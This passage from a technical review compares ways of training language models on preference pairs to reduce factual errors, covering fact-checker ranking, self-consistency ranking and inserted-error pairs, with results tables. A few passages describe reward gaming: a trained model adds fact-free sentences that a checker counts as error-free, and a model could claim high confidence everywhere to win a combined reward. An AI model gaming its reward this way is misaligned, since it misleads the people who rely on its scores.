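The effect on biographies was much smaller in FLAME than in Tian and colleagues' trial. With factuality pairs alone, the error rate fell from 55.3% to 52.9%, a relative reduction of 4%. FLAME's training prompts covered all subjects instead of only biographies, it had about a quarter as many pairs, and its test included obscure people. These differences could explain the smaller effect, but no experiment has tested them separately.

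### Removing the wrongly labelled sentences

DPO raises the probability of false sentences in the chosen response and lowers that of true sentences in the rejected one. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, left both out of the loss. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its sentences, so the change $\Delta(y)$ also splits into one term $\Delta(s_i)$ for each sentence $s_i$, given the text before it. Mask-DPO keeps only the terms whose label is right:

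$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{s_i \in y_w,\ \text{true}} \Delta(s_i) \;-\; \sum_{s_j \in y_l,\ \text{false}} \Delta(s_j)\Big]\Big).$$

The masked sentences still serve as context for later ones, but the model gets no direct push towards or away from them.

Masking whole sentences is imprecise, as the Tarrant samples show. Both false claims in sample A are in its second sentence, so the mask removes that sentence, including its true claims about Manchester and the Elgar concerto. Both sentences of sample B contain a false claim, so the mask removes neither, and training still makes the sample's five true claims less likely. With the mask, the loss pushes 11 claims the right way and five the wrong way. This ratio is only slightly better than that of ordinary DPO, which pushes 13 the right way and seven the wrong way. Gu and colleagues expect finer labels to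 work better, but say no suitable annotator exists yet.

They trained Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a model from July 2024, on 8,046 questions covering 2,682 topics. For each question the model wrote 32 answers. A second model called ANAH-v2, trained to detect hallucinations, labelled every sentence, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares of clean sentences formed the pair. The test used 177 questions on new topics and the 183 biographies from the FActScore benchmark. For comparison, the team also applied Tian and colleagues' recipe to the same model. These are the error rates:

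| Training | Test questions, by ANAH-v2 | Test questions, by FActScore | Biographies, by FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.8% | 80.6% | 69.7% |
| Tian and colleagues' recipe | 43.2% | 77.3% | 62.0% |
| DPO without the mask | 31.6% | 76.6% | not reported |
| DPO with the mask | 22.5% | 74.4% | 60.6% |

The mask helps by both measures, but the size of the benefit depends on the checker. The full method cuts the error rate by 56% as measured by ANAH-v2, which also ranked the training pairs, and by 8% on the same questions as measured by FActScore. ANAH-v2 scores sentences while FActScore scores claims, so their figures needn't match. Still, a gap this wide suggests that part of the improvement is specific to ANAH-v2. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they take the improvement on both measures as a sign that it isn't serious.

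They also conclude that the choice of checker for building the pairs matters a lot, because plain DPO with ANAH-v2 labels did better than Tian and colleagues' recipe with FActScore labels. The difference is 11.6 points when measured with ANAH-v2, more than the 9.1 points that the mask adds, but 0.8 points when measured with FActScore.

Another of their tests changed the source of the answers. Training on pairs from a different model, InternLM2 7B, gave an error rate of 40.6% by ANAH-v2, compared with 22.5% for the model's own samples. In a third version, Llama wrote the chosen responses with a reference document in the prompt and the rejected ones without it. These chosen responses should have been the most accurate, yet training on them raised the error rate to 60.6%, above that of the untrained model. This fits the argument that a model learns badly from chosen responses containing facts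 it wouldn't produce by itself, and FLAME's pilot study found the same. The test is weak evidence about inserted errors, because an inserted-error pair can keep the model's own answer as the chosen response.

The error rate after training also depended on the randomness of the samples. It was 34.7% at a temperature of 0.25 and 24.0% at 0.75. When samples are too alike, few pairs contain a useful contrast.

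### Transfer beyond the training topics

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained two models only on biographies of celebrities. They used FActScore to build about 2,750 pairs of sampled answers for each model. They then tested the models on 44 new biographies and three other tasks, which were 100 open-ended prompts from FAVA, 986 questions with a false premise, and 946 questions with short answers. The table shows the error rate before and after DPO, which for the two sets of questions is the share of wrong answers.

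| Test | Llama-2 7B Chat | Llama-3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| biographies | 17.9% → 12.7% | 13.6% → 8.1% |
| other open-ended prompts | 39.6% → 37.6% | 30.9% → 27.7% |
| questions with a false premise | 77.0% → 63.8% | 17.1% → 44.0% |
| questions with short answers | 31.9% → 34.9% | 25.7% → 29.8% |

DPO removed 29% of one model's errors on biographies and 41% of the other's. On other open-ended prompts, it removed 5% and 10%. Both models got worse at answering short questions. Llama-3 also lost 27 points at detecting false premises, far more than the maximum drop of 8.47% given in the paper's introduction.

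Tian and colleagues also tested transfer, and interpreted the result more favourably. Training Llama-2-Chat only on medical questions reduced its error rate on biographies from 22.6% to 20.4%. Training it only on biographies reduced its error rate on medical questions from 38.1% to 36.5%. Training on the matching task gave two to three times as much improvement.

Yuan and colleagues considered whether transfer was weak because training barely changed the model's behaviour on other tasks or because it changed that behaviour in the wrong way. For each token in a trained Llama-2 model's answers, they checked whether the untrained model would have ranked it equally high. Biographies had almost three times as many tokens with a changed rank as the FAVA answers did, so the team concluded that training had changed behaviour on other tasks too little. This conclusion is reasonable for open-ended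 prompts, but it doesn't explain Llama-3's results on false premises, where behaviour clearly changed a lot.

To fix this, they added pairs about single claims. They extracted claims from the sampled biographies and repeatedly asked the model whether each was true. When its answers conflicted, they paired a right verdict with a wrong one. Adding 2,063 of these pairs lowered Llama-2's error rate on FAVA from 37.6% to 36.3%, but raised Llama-3's from 27.7% to 30.5%, almost back to its level before any training. Llama-3's gains came on the two question-answering tests, so the paper's reported average improvement of 3.45% is weak evidence of improvement on long answers.

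Gu and colleagues got better transfer, probably because their training questions covered thousands of topics. Their model's FActScore on biographies rose by 9.1 points, although the training set contained no questions from that benchmark. They also trained on a third of the data, selected in two different ways. With one question on each of the 2,682 topics, the error rate measured by ANAH-v2 was 31.0%. With the same number of questions on only 894 topics, it was 35.0%.

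To explain this, they propose that a model stores related topics close together and hallucinates by mixing up neighbours, so training on one topic also helps those nearby. To test this, they split the training topics by distance from the test topics, using Llama's own internal representations. Training on the nearer half gave an error rate of 26.6%, and training on the farther half gave 31.1%. Two random halves differed by only about half a point, and distances from other models' representations were much less predictive. The result supports some kind of spillover between related facts, which couldn't occur in the slot example because its logits were independent. It doesn't show whether the spillover comes from the chosen or the rejected responses.

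More pairs on the same kind of subject seem to add little. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2, accuracy on biographies and FAVA soon stopped improving as the number of pairs grew, and accuracy on short questions fell steeply. Pairs with a wider gap in FActScore weren't reliably better either. Outside biographies, gaps of 0.1 to 0.2 worked best. FLAME increased its factuality pairs from 3,315 to 5,126 by using more pairings for each prompt, but FActScore on biographies rose only from 44.9 to 45.0.

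### Newer trials and the missing comparison

These four trials show that training on fact-checked samples can reduce errors, and that the model's own samples work better than another model's, at least in Gu and colleagues' test. None of the trials trained a comparison model on inserted-error pairs, so they can't show whether altering details in the same answers would have worked as well or better.

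The models in these trials are also old, released from February 2023 to July 2024. A model that makes fewer errors may repeat a larger share of them in nearly every sample, and ranking samples does little to correct those errors. If so, the gains on current models would be smaller, but the trials don't test this.

More recent researchers still use this method, often as a baseline. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies DPO to a DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model. It samples answers to 7,993 open-ended questions from models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, so some answers must come from models other than the one being trained. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question form a pair. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* samples ten answers per prompt and ranks them with VeriScore. It drops any prompt for which no pair meets its conditions, leaving 3,700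 pairs.

*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) applies the method to summaries of patient records, where the checker compares each claim with the patient's documents. Its rule for choosing among versions of the trained model excludes any whose summaries, on average, are less than 95% of the original length or lose more than half a claim. The design also includes a control model trained only on the chosen responses, which separates the effect of imitating better answers from that of rejecting worse ones.

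Other researchers have dropped fixed pairs. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that draws fresh answers throughout training and favours those that score above the average of their group. An answer with $N$ claims earns

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - \epsilon),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is correct and 0 if not, and $\epsilon$ is a fixed cost per claim. An answer that breaks the format or fails a test of relevance earns $-1$ instead. A claim that is correct with probability $p$ adds $p - \epsilon$ on average, so the model gains by stating it only if $p$ exceeds $\epsilon$. The reward applies only to the tokens that state the claims. This gives credit more precisely than whole-answer DPO and uses the fresh samples that Tajwar and colleagues found helpful, but it requires fact-checking throughout training.

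### The cost and the errors of the checker

Fact-checking by hand would make this method impractical. Tian and colleagues cite a figure of nine minutes for a professional to check one biography, so their 2,880 training biographies would take 432 hours. An automatic checker does this work instead, checking about 58,000 claims at roughly 20 per biography.

Choosing only the best and worst of many samples takes more answers per pair. Gu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions, about 257,000 in total, to get at most one pair per question. Tian and colleagues got up to 4.5 pairs for every biography they checked, but these pairs overlap heavily, so they carry less new information than the same number of separate pairs would.

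A developer with a checker can also skip training and use the checker to pick the best of several answers. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the untrained model's best answer out of 16 had an error rate of 26.6%, compared with 29.3% for a single answer from the trained model with the same sampling settings. ANAH-v2 both picked and scored the answers, which biases the first figure downward. Training takes less computation in the long run, because the developer runs the checks once instead of for every prompt.

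Automatic checkers make many mistakes. *FLAME* ranked answers by the number of errors that each version of its checker found, and compared these rankings with one based on human annotations. The best version had a Kendall correlation of 0.34 with the human ranking. Leaving ties aside, this means that the checker and the humans agreed on the order of two answers about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is only a rough guide to the quality of the training pairs, because the test compared error counts across different prompts, while the pairs are based on the share of correct claims in answers to the same prompt. Checking whole sentences instead of claims lowered the correlation to 0.25.

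The checker's random mistakes matter less when the gap between the two answers is larger. If two answers have 20 claims each, with 14 correct in one and 16 in the other, a checker that gets each verdict wrong 20% of the time ranks them correctly about 71% of the time, excluding ties. With 12 and 18 correct claims, the figure rises to about 94%. This is a reason to pair the best answer with the worst. But the highest of 32 scores is also more likely to have benefited from checker mistakes, so the true gap is usually smaller than the measured one.

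Systematic mistakes are worse, because they don't average out and the model can learn them. ANAH-v2 labels some sentences as containing no facts, and Gu and colleagues count these as error-free. Adding empty sentences can therefore raise an answer's score. Their example of an answer after training, about a Māori pendant called a hei-tiki, ends with such a sentence, expressing hope that the reader now understands what a hei-tiki is.

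Removing such sentences from the score isn't straightforward either. FLAME had the model identify sentences that needed no checking and excluded them, but the FActScore on biographies fell from 45.0 to 42.9, probably because the model often misjudged which sentences contained facts.

Better checkers search for evidence in several steps. *EAVer* (2026) describes one that groups related claims before searching. In the chosen responses of its preference pairs, it averaged 3.69 searches for about 20 verdicts, whereas FActScore runs a search for every claim. The checker sometimes found the right evidence but gave the wrong verdict. To correct this, its developers trained it with DPO on pairs that are identical except for the verdicts. They avoided independently sampled pairs because those would also differ in how the checker searched and used its evidence, and the checker might learn from those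 differences instead.

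## Training on samples ranked by the model's own confidence

Ranking samples by the model's confidence requires no reference text. When asked the same question repeatedly, a model tends to give the same answer if it has learned the fact well and different answers if it is guessing. If this holds often enough, consistency can substitute for a fact-check.

### Twenty answers to one question

Tian and colleagues call their version FactTune-MC, for "model confidence", and the version with FActScore labels FactTune-FS. The two differ only in how they score the sampled answers. FactTune-MC works as follows:

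1. GPT-3.5 splits an answer into claims.
2. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question about its key fact.
3. Llama-1 7B answers each question 20 times.
4. A program groups the answers that are the same.
5. The share of answers in the largest group is the claim's score, and the average over all claims is the answer's score.

The question has to be specific. A model could answer "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" with "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, even if it would always answer "cello" when asked which instrument he plays.

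Sample A from the Tarrant example contains the claim that she was born in Leeds, so the question is "In which city was Ilona Tarrant born?" Suppose the 20 answers are Leeds 13 times, York four times, Bradford twice and Sheffield once. The claim scores 13/20, or 0.65.

Sample B gives her birthplace as York. That claim leads to the same question, so it also scores 0.65, although only four of the 20 answers agree with it. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, point out that FactTune-MC ignores the claim itself in this way. The score can't show which sample has the right birthplace. Answers score higher when they stick to matters on which the model is consistent.

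This can still pick the more accurate answer. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated, so that an answer it gives with probability $p$ is right in a share $p$ of cases. The claim is itself a draw from the same distribution, so it is correct with probability

$$\sum_k p_k^2 = 0.65^2 + 0.20^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.05^2 \approx 0.48.$$

If 19 of the 20 answers had agreed, the figure would be about 0.91. Claims about settled matters are true more often, even though nobody has compared them with the majority answer.

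### Results on biographies and medical questions

The 2023 preprint gives these error rates. The first column of figures is for the model after only imitation training, usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the last two rows, that column is instead for the chat model without further training.

| Model | Task | Before DPO | Confidence ranking | FActScore ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B | biographies | 43.2% | 21.7% | 18.8% |
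| Llama-1 7B | medical questions | 37.0% | 35.8% | 29.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | biographies | 29.9% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | medical questions | 36.5% | 29.6% | 21.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat | biographies | 25.2% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat | medical questions | 36.4% | 35.5% | 31.8% |

On biographies, confidence ranking achieved 75% to 88% of the reduction that FActScore ranking did, though partly with answers that contained fewer correct claims. On medical questions, it achieved 16% to 47%. Llama-2-Chat and Llama-1 had the weakest relative gains, both on medical questions. For Llama-1, the share of correct claims rose only from 0.630 to 0.642, and the number of false claims per answer also rose, from 6.31 to 6.88.

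The questions' wording may be part of the reason. The example questions given to GPT-3.5 for biographies ask for a year, a college or a city. Those for breast cancer are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the symptoms include a change in the size or shape of the breast. A model that always answered "yes" would score 1 on these whether the claim was true or false, and with two possible answers, the largest group of matching answers can't fall below half. Tian and colleagues don't test this explanation.

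The table's results have two other limitations. All the confidence samples came from Llama-1, so the Llama-2 rows show the effect of training on samples ranked by another model's confidence. The human fact-check covered only the models trained with FActScore labels, so all the evidence for FactTune-MC comes from automatic evaluation.

Tian and colleagues also varied the scoring procedure. In one version, a program finds the named entities in an answer (or noun phrases, for medical answers) and has the model regenerate each one repeatedly, which removes the need for GPT-3.5. Another version uses GPT-3.5 to check whether two answers are equivalent, instead of a program that compares their words after dropping common ones like "the". These runs used 12 samples, so their error rates aren't comparable with those above.

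| What the model regenerates | How answers are grouped | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| named entities | string matching | 30.7% | 32.7% |
| answers about whole claims | string matching | 16.0% | 32.7% |
| answers about whole claims | GPT-3.5 | 20.6% | 33.2% |

Using named entities requires no stronger model, but it did much worse than using whole claims on biographies. On medical questions, whole claims did no better except with entropy scoring, which measures how spread out the groups are. The error rate was then 28.9% with whole claims and 34.0% with named entities.

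String matching beat GPT-3.5, which surprised Tian and colleagues. They suggest that string matching always errs in the same direction, which leaves the ranking mostly intact, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions. They say string matching underestimates the entropy. Treating "New York" and "New York City" as different answers should overestimate it, but their argument holds for a consistent error in either direction.

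### Agreement across whole answers

FactTune-MC doesn't need reference text, but it requires many model calls. Chen and colleagues count about two calls to GPT-3.5 and 20 to the base model for each claim. Ten biographies with 20 claims each would need about 400 calls to GPT-3.5 and 4,000 to the base model.

An alternative, Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization (ACPO), scores sampled answers by how much they agree with one another. The model answers each question 30 times. A program splits the answers into sentences and treats each sentence as one claim. A small language model converts the sentences to vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups those with similar meanings. Each sentence in a cluster of two or more adds one point to its answer's score, and each sentence on its own subtracts one. An answer with four clustered sentences and one unclustered sentence therefore scores 3. The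 highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair, and training uses ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$.

Building a pair this way takes 3.3 seconds after sampling, compared with 922 seconds when GPT-4 verifies the sentences. Unlike FactTune-MC's score, this one also depends on the claim's content. But the method clusters whole sentences, so two that differ only in "Leeds" and "York" may well end up in the same cluster.

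Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B and Phi-3 mini, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 2,097 questions from LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed answers on many topics. The main comparison is with FactAlign, which uses claim labels from FActScore. The published results compare ACPO at temperature 0 with the other models at 0.5 or 0.6, and give ACPO an average lead of 1.95 points over FactAlign. An appendix to Chen and colleagues' preprint has every model at temperature 0, which gives these error rates:

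| Model | Test | Untrained | FactAlign | ACPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | LongFact | 20.5% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | biographies | 44.7% | 42.4% | 42.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | LongFact | 20.2% | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| Phi-3 mini | biographies | 57.1% | 51.6% | 48.2% |

The average lead shrinks to 1.2 points, and all of it comes from Phi-3, whose answers also lost about a fifth of their claims. FactAlign trains with a different loss, KTO, so the comparison changes both the loss and the source of the labels. The result is reasonable evidence that agreement can compete with fact-checking, but it doesn't isolate the value of either signal. Chen and colleagues didn't run FactTune-MC, which would have needed about two million GPT-3.5 calls on LongFact.

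Without the penalty for isolated sentences, Phi-3's error rate on biographies after training was 53.1% instead of 48.2%. Using the same score to choose among several answers from the untrained model also did worse than training, with an error rate of 54.3%.

### Asking the model whether a claim is true

A model may be able to classify a claim as false even if it would write that claim itself. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, therefore ask the model to judge claims instead of answering questions. GPT-3.5 again extracts the claims and writes the questions. The model is given a question with the proposed answer and chooses between "True" and "False". A claim's score is the probability the model gives to "True", and the sampled answers are ranked for DPO by their average claim score.

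The Llama models were overconfident when used this way. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with about 82,000 prompts from Wikipedia and the BIG-bench collection of test questions. They sampled the model's answers, compared them with the known correct ones, and trained a copy of the model to judge which were right. The tuned judge ranks biographies without a reference text, but it was trained on outside labels on other subjects. The table shows error rates on biographies.

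| Source of the ranking | Llama-1 7B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 69.3% | 59.5% |
| FactTune-MC | 69.1% | 57.3% |
| self-evaluation, untuned | 68.7% | 57.3% |
| self-evaluation, tuned | 61.7% | 53.5% |

Neither method that relied on the model's raw confidence helped much. FactTune-MC, which had halved Llama-1's error rate in Tian and colleagues' trial, barely changed the error rate here. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they used too few training prompts. Their test was also much harder for the untrained model, which may have had less correct knowledge for training to bring out. Whatever the cause, the large gain in the original trial doesn't carry over to every set of biographies.

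A separate test of the judge fits the poor medical results. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to a question from a medical licensing exam, Llama-2 7B gave the correct one a higher score 53% of the time, or 60% after tuning. On common-sense questions the figures were 80% and 85%. (Exam questions are harder than questions about common symptoms.)

### When the model is consistently wrong

All these scores treat agreement as a sign of truth, so a falsehood that the model repeats every time will look like knowledge. The effect of training on that falsehood depends on the score.

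Suppose a biography should say "cello", but the model writes "violin" 90% of the time and "cello" 10%. Two samples will differ on the instrument in 18% of pairs, and a fact-checker would count "cello" in its answer's favour every time. A score based on how many samples agree with the claim would favour "violin" instead and train the model away from the truth. FactTune-MC gives both words 0.9, so it has no preference between them. However, it favours answers that mention the instrument over answers that instead include a true fact the model is less confident about.

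ACPO is more lenient than it looks, because a sentence escapes the penalty if it has a match in just one of the other 29 answers. If sentences naming different instruments form separate clusters, the true sentence, which says "cello", has a match about 95% of the time. If the model wrote "cello" only 1% of the time, that sentence would be penalized in about three cases out of four.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such errors are in Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, using short questions about science and trivia. It called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's most likely answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. So as models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors are ones that confidence ranking can't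 detect.

They also measured how often a detection method gives an error a worse score than a correct answer, where 50% is chance. A method based on the spread of sampled answers did so 82% to 92% of the time for inconsistent errors and 36% to 54% for self-consistent ones. The second range follows almost directly from the definition, since self-consistent errors are the ones with no spread. The results for self-evaluation, in which the model judges its own claims, are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee a low score. Self-evaluation scored 67% to 85% for inconsistent errors and 53% to 75% for self-consistent ones, so it can help detect errors that the spread misses, but not reliably.

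These were short answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. At higher temperatures fewer errors would be perfectly consistent, and the share could be different in biographies.

Chen and colleagues tried a second round of ACPO by sampling from the trained Phi-3, ranking the new answers and training again. The average consistency score rose from 1.27 to 2.30, but the error rate on biographies also rose, from 48.2% to 51.8%. They blame overfitting, since the first round had already gone through the data 25 times. The consistency score is also a sum over sentences, and the second model made more claims, so part of the score's rise may reflect longer answers.

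### Calibration and the limits of what the model knows

Despite this objection, a ranking can be useful without every claim being right. If the model's confidence is calibrated, the average confidence over an answer's claims equals its expected precision, confident errors included. Over thousands of pairs, the answers with the higher average confidence will then be more accurate on average. The argument is only as sound as the calibration, which varies with the subject. *Think Through Uncertainty* had an untrained model state its confidence in each claim of its long answers. Correct claims received higher confidence than incorrect ones 69% of the time on biographies, but only 54% on FactBench, a more varied set of prompts. FactTune-MC's results show a similar divide between biographies and medical questions.

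A second argument for using confidence is that a fact-checker can reward a lucky guess, and a model trained on such guesses may learn to guess more. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* argues that training should instead make a model's answers consistent with the base model's existing knowledge. In its tests on a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards confidence raised the FActScore from 48.7% to 52.7%, about as much as DPO on FActScore-ranked pairs, which reached 53.0%. Starting from the base model, self-evaluation raised the score from 46.8% to 52.0%, while reinforcement learning on FActScore itself reached 54.8%. However, the answers trained with self-evaluation lost most of their correct claims on LongFact.

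The paper acknowledges that training could reinforce mistakes in the base model's knowledge. Its method therefore checks the base model's claims against Wikipedia first. DPO with the resulting scores reached 54.9%, slightly higher than DPO with FActScore. This supports training the model within what it already knows, provided that its confident errors have been removed.

*Think Through Uncertainty* makes a similar compromise. Before DPO, an outside checker verifies each claim, and a larger model rewrites the stated confidences to match the verdicts. The corrected text is the chosen response, and the original, which makes the same claims, is the rejected one. This stage raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 49.2% to 64.7%, probably because the system can then drop low-confidence claims from the final answer. The paper also warns against rewarding accuracy and calibration together,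 because the model can earn that reward most easily by declaring high confidence in everything.

Other remedies keep the model's own labels but allow for some being wrong. *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) argues that ordinary DPO can overfit to wrong labels because it treats every pair as equally reliable. Its method discards problems on which the model's programs disagree too much or all behave alike, then adapts the loss to each remaining pair's reliability. For factual claims, a second model may be the better safeguard. In Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one.

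## Training on answers with deliberately inserted errors

Inserted-error pairs don't need to be ranked, so their labels don't depend on a checker's judgment of two flawed answers or on the model's confidence in them. A label can still be wrong if the editor replaces one false statement with another or accidentally writes something true.

### Making a pair

The full procedure has four steps:

1. The trainer picks a starting answer, which can be a person's reference answer, a stronger model's answer or a sample from the model in training.
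2. A checker confirms the details that the editor will change.
3. A language model rewrites a copy, changing some names, dates, numbers or events.
4. A second check confirms that the new details are false and that the rest of the copy still matches the original.

The starting answer usually becomes the chosen response, so its source matters. A reference answer is probably the most accurate, but it may contain facts that the model would never produce. In FLAME's pilot study, training a model to prefer answers written with the help of retrieved documents made it less factual. An answer sampled from the model avoids this problem but contains the model's own errors.

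Changing one fact can also make an answer contradict itself. Suppose Ilona Tarrant's biography gives her birth year as 1951 and her age when she retired in 2012 as 61. If the editor changes only the birth year, her age no longer matches the dates, and the model could learn to avoid bad arithmetic without learning anything about when she was born. Changing her age as well removes the contradiction but adds another false claim.

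If the prompt includes a source text, a trainer can create an error by changing the source instead of the answer. To test error detectors, *Detecting Hallucination and Coverage Errors in Retrieval Augmented Generation for Controversial Topics* (2024) deleted an argument from the source, which left the unchanged response unsupported. This doesn't work for biographies written from memory, because their prompts contain no source.

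### Two corruption prompts

F-DPO (Chaduvula and colleagues) and *KnowTuning* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) use very different instructions for the editor.

| | F-DPO | KnowTuning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting answer | a response from a preference dataset that a judge labelled factual | the reference answer in a question-answering dataset |
| What the editor receives | the question and the whole answer | a list of facts extracted from the answer |
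| Number of errors | two or three | every fact on the list |
| Kind of error | subtle and plausible | incorrect, with three worked examples |
| Form of the rejected response | a fluent, confident rewrite | the altered facts strung together |

The errors in KnowTuning's worked examples are crude. "Sandworms are huge" becomes "Sandworms are tiny", apple trees grow only in Antarctica, and an inflation rate set by the treasury department is instead set by random selection. A model would rarely make these errors, so training it to reject them teaches it little. F-DPO's request for subtle errors should produce more useful ones, but the editor has no information about which mistakes the trained model tends to make.

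Neither prompt specifies how many errors should concern names, dates, numbers or events, so the mix depends on which kinds the editor tends to insert. Neither paper describes checking that the altered details are false. In F-DPO's eight-stage pipeline, the factuality judge labels responses before the editor makes the altered copies, and no later stage judges those copies.

### F-DPO

Chaduvula and colleagues started with about 80,000 pairs from Skywork Reward-Preference, a collection in which people and models had marked the better response. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled every response as factual or hallucinated. Its instructions were strict, so one unverifiable statement or missing critical fact was enough for the second label. A language model then wrote altered copies of factual responses. The team merged these with the relabelled pairs and balanced the mixture:

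| Chosen response | Rejected response | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| factual | factual | 15,000 |
| factual | hallucinated | 20,000 |
| hallucinated | hallucinated | 10,000 |

If each altered copy is paired with its original as the rejected response, the 20,000 pairs in the second row include all the inserted-error pairs. The paper doesn't report how many there are.

F-DPO makes two changes to ordinary DPO. The first is label flipping, which swaps the two responses when the chosen one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. The second is a margin $\lambda$ in the loss:

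$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l) - \lambda d]\big).$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the chosen response is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, and 0 otherwise. The main experiments use $\lambda = 100$.

The margin keeps training updates large for longer. With $\beta = 0.1$, once the chosen response has gained 20 in log-probability relative to the rejected one, the sigmoid factor that scales each update has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12 in ordinary DPO. With the margin, it is still above 0.99 and stays near 1 until the gain approaches 100.

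For an inserted-error pair with two altered words, a gain of 100 would mean multiplying the odds of each true word against its false replacement by about $e^{50}$. Training therefore keeps raising these odds long after the true word has become the more likely one. In the paper's experiments, larger margins gave better results up to 100, with diminishing returns beyond that.

Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models and had GPT-4o-mini score their answers from 0 to 10 for factuality. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5. The first four columns of figures come from held-out prompts in the same data, and the last two from AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 instructions.

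| Model | Untrained | DPO | DPO with flipping | F-DPO | AlpacaEval, untrained | AlpacaEval, F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | not reported | 30.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% |
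| Gemma-2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | not reported | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

On the held-out prompts, F-DPO had a lower error rate than ordinary DPO on all seven models and a lower rate than the untrained model on six. On Gemma-2 2B, the rate rose from 9.8% before training to 11.6% after F-DPO, although the abstract claims consistent reductions relative to both. Across three random seeds on Llama-3.2 1B, the gap between F-DPO and ordinary DPO averaged about 12 points, with standard errors below one point, so the difference isn't noise.

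Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse. It trained on the same 45,000 pairs, but without flipping, so some of its chosen responses were the hallucinated ones. The results for DPO with flipping are more informative about the data, because that method combines the standard loss with corrected labels. With flipping, the rate halved for Qwen2.5 14B and fell by a third for Qwen3 8B, but it changed by less than a point for the other three models. Most of F-DPO's advantage on these models therefore came from the margin, except on Gemma-2 9B, where flipping alone did slightly better.

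The paper also tests the margin without flipping. In that test, Qwen3 8B and Qwen2 7B have the same factuality score, hallucination rate (15.0%) and win rate, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

The held-out results probably overstate how much more accurate the models became. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the answers, so F-DPO could have taught the models to meet GPT-4o-mini's particular standards. Its scores had a correlation of 0.8 with human scores on a sample of answers, so they are probably not meaningless, but the training labels and the scores could still share a bias.

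The factuality score also measures things other than factual accuracy. One held-out prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The ordinary DPO model complied and scored 1.0 for factuality, while the F-DPO model declined the harmful part and scored 9.0. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models being more willing to refuse. On AlpacaEval, where the untrained models had few answers below 5, F-DPO improved four models and made three slightly worse. The largest drop was in Qwen3 8B, which had improved the most on the held-out prompts.

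The threshold is also too lenient for the test to measure an error rate. The scoring prompt includes an instruction not to be a harsh critic, and an answer with two wrong dates could easily score 6. The altered copies contain this kind of error, so the test may not show whether training made such errors rarer.

F-DPO's ablations vary the flipping, the size of the margin, the amount of data and whether to keep pairs in which both responses are hallucinated. No run leaves out the altered copies or uses them alone, so the results don't show whether inserting errors helped.

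### KnowTuning

Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2 models on 4,000 general questions from the human-written Dolly set and, separately, on 4,000 medical questions from MedQuAD. They first trained the models to imitate the reference answers, along with extra questions and answers about the facts the models predicted least well. They then applied DPO with three kinds of rejected response: one with half the facts missing, one with every fact falsified, and one with the facts in random order. GPT-3.5 wrote the chosen response by rephrasing the reference answer. The loss also included a small imitation term for the chosen response.

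The main comparison is with Tian and colleagues' method, which here ranked sampled answers by how many of their facts agreed with the reference answer. GPT-3.5 also judged the facts in the final test. The last two columns give correct and false facts per answer, with the figures for sampled pairs first.

| Model and test | Imitation only, error rate | Sampled pairs, error rate | KnowTuning, error rate | Correct facts | False facts |
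|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, Dolly | 19.2% | 14.6% | 14.1% | 11.3 → 14.4 | 1.9 → 2.4 |
| Llama-2 7B, MedQuAD | 9.7% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 12.8 → 18.0 | 0.8 → 1.0 |
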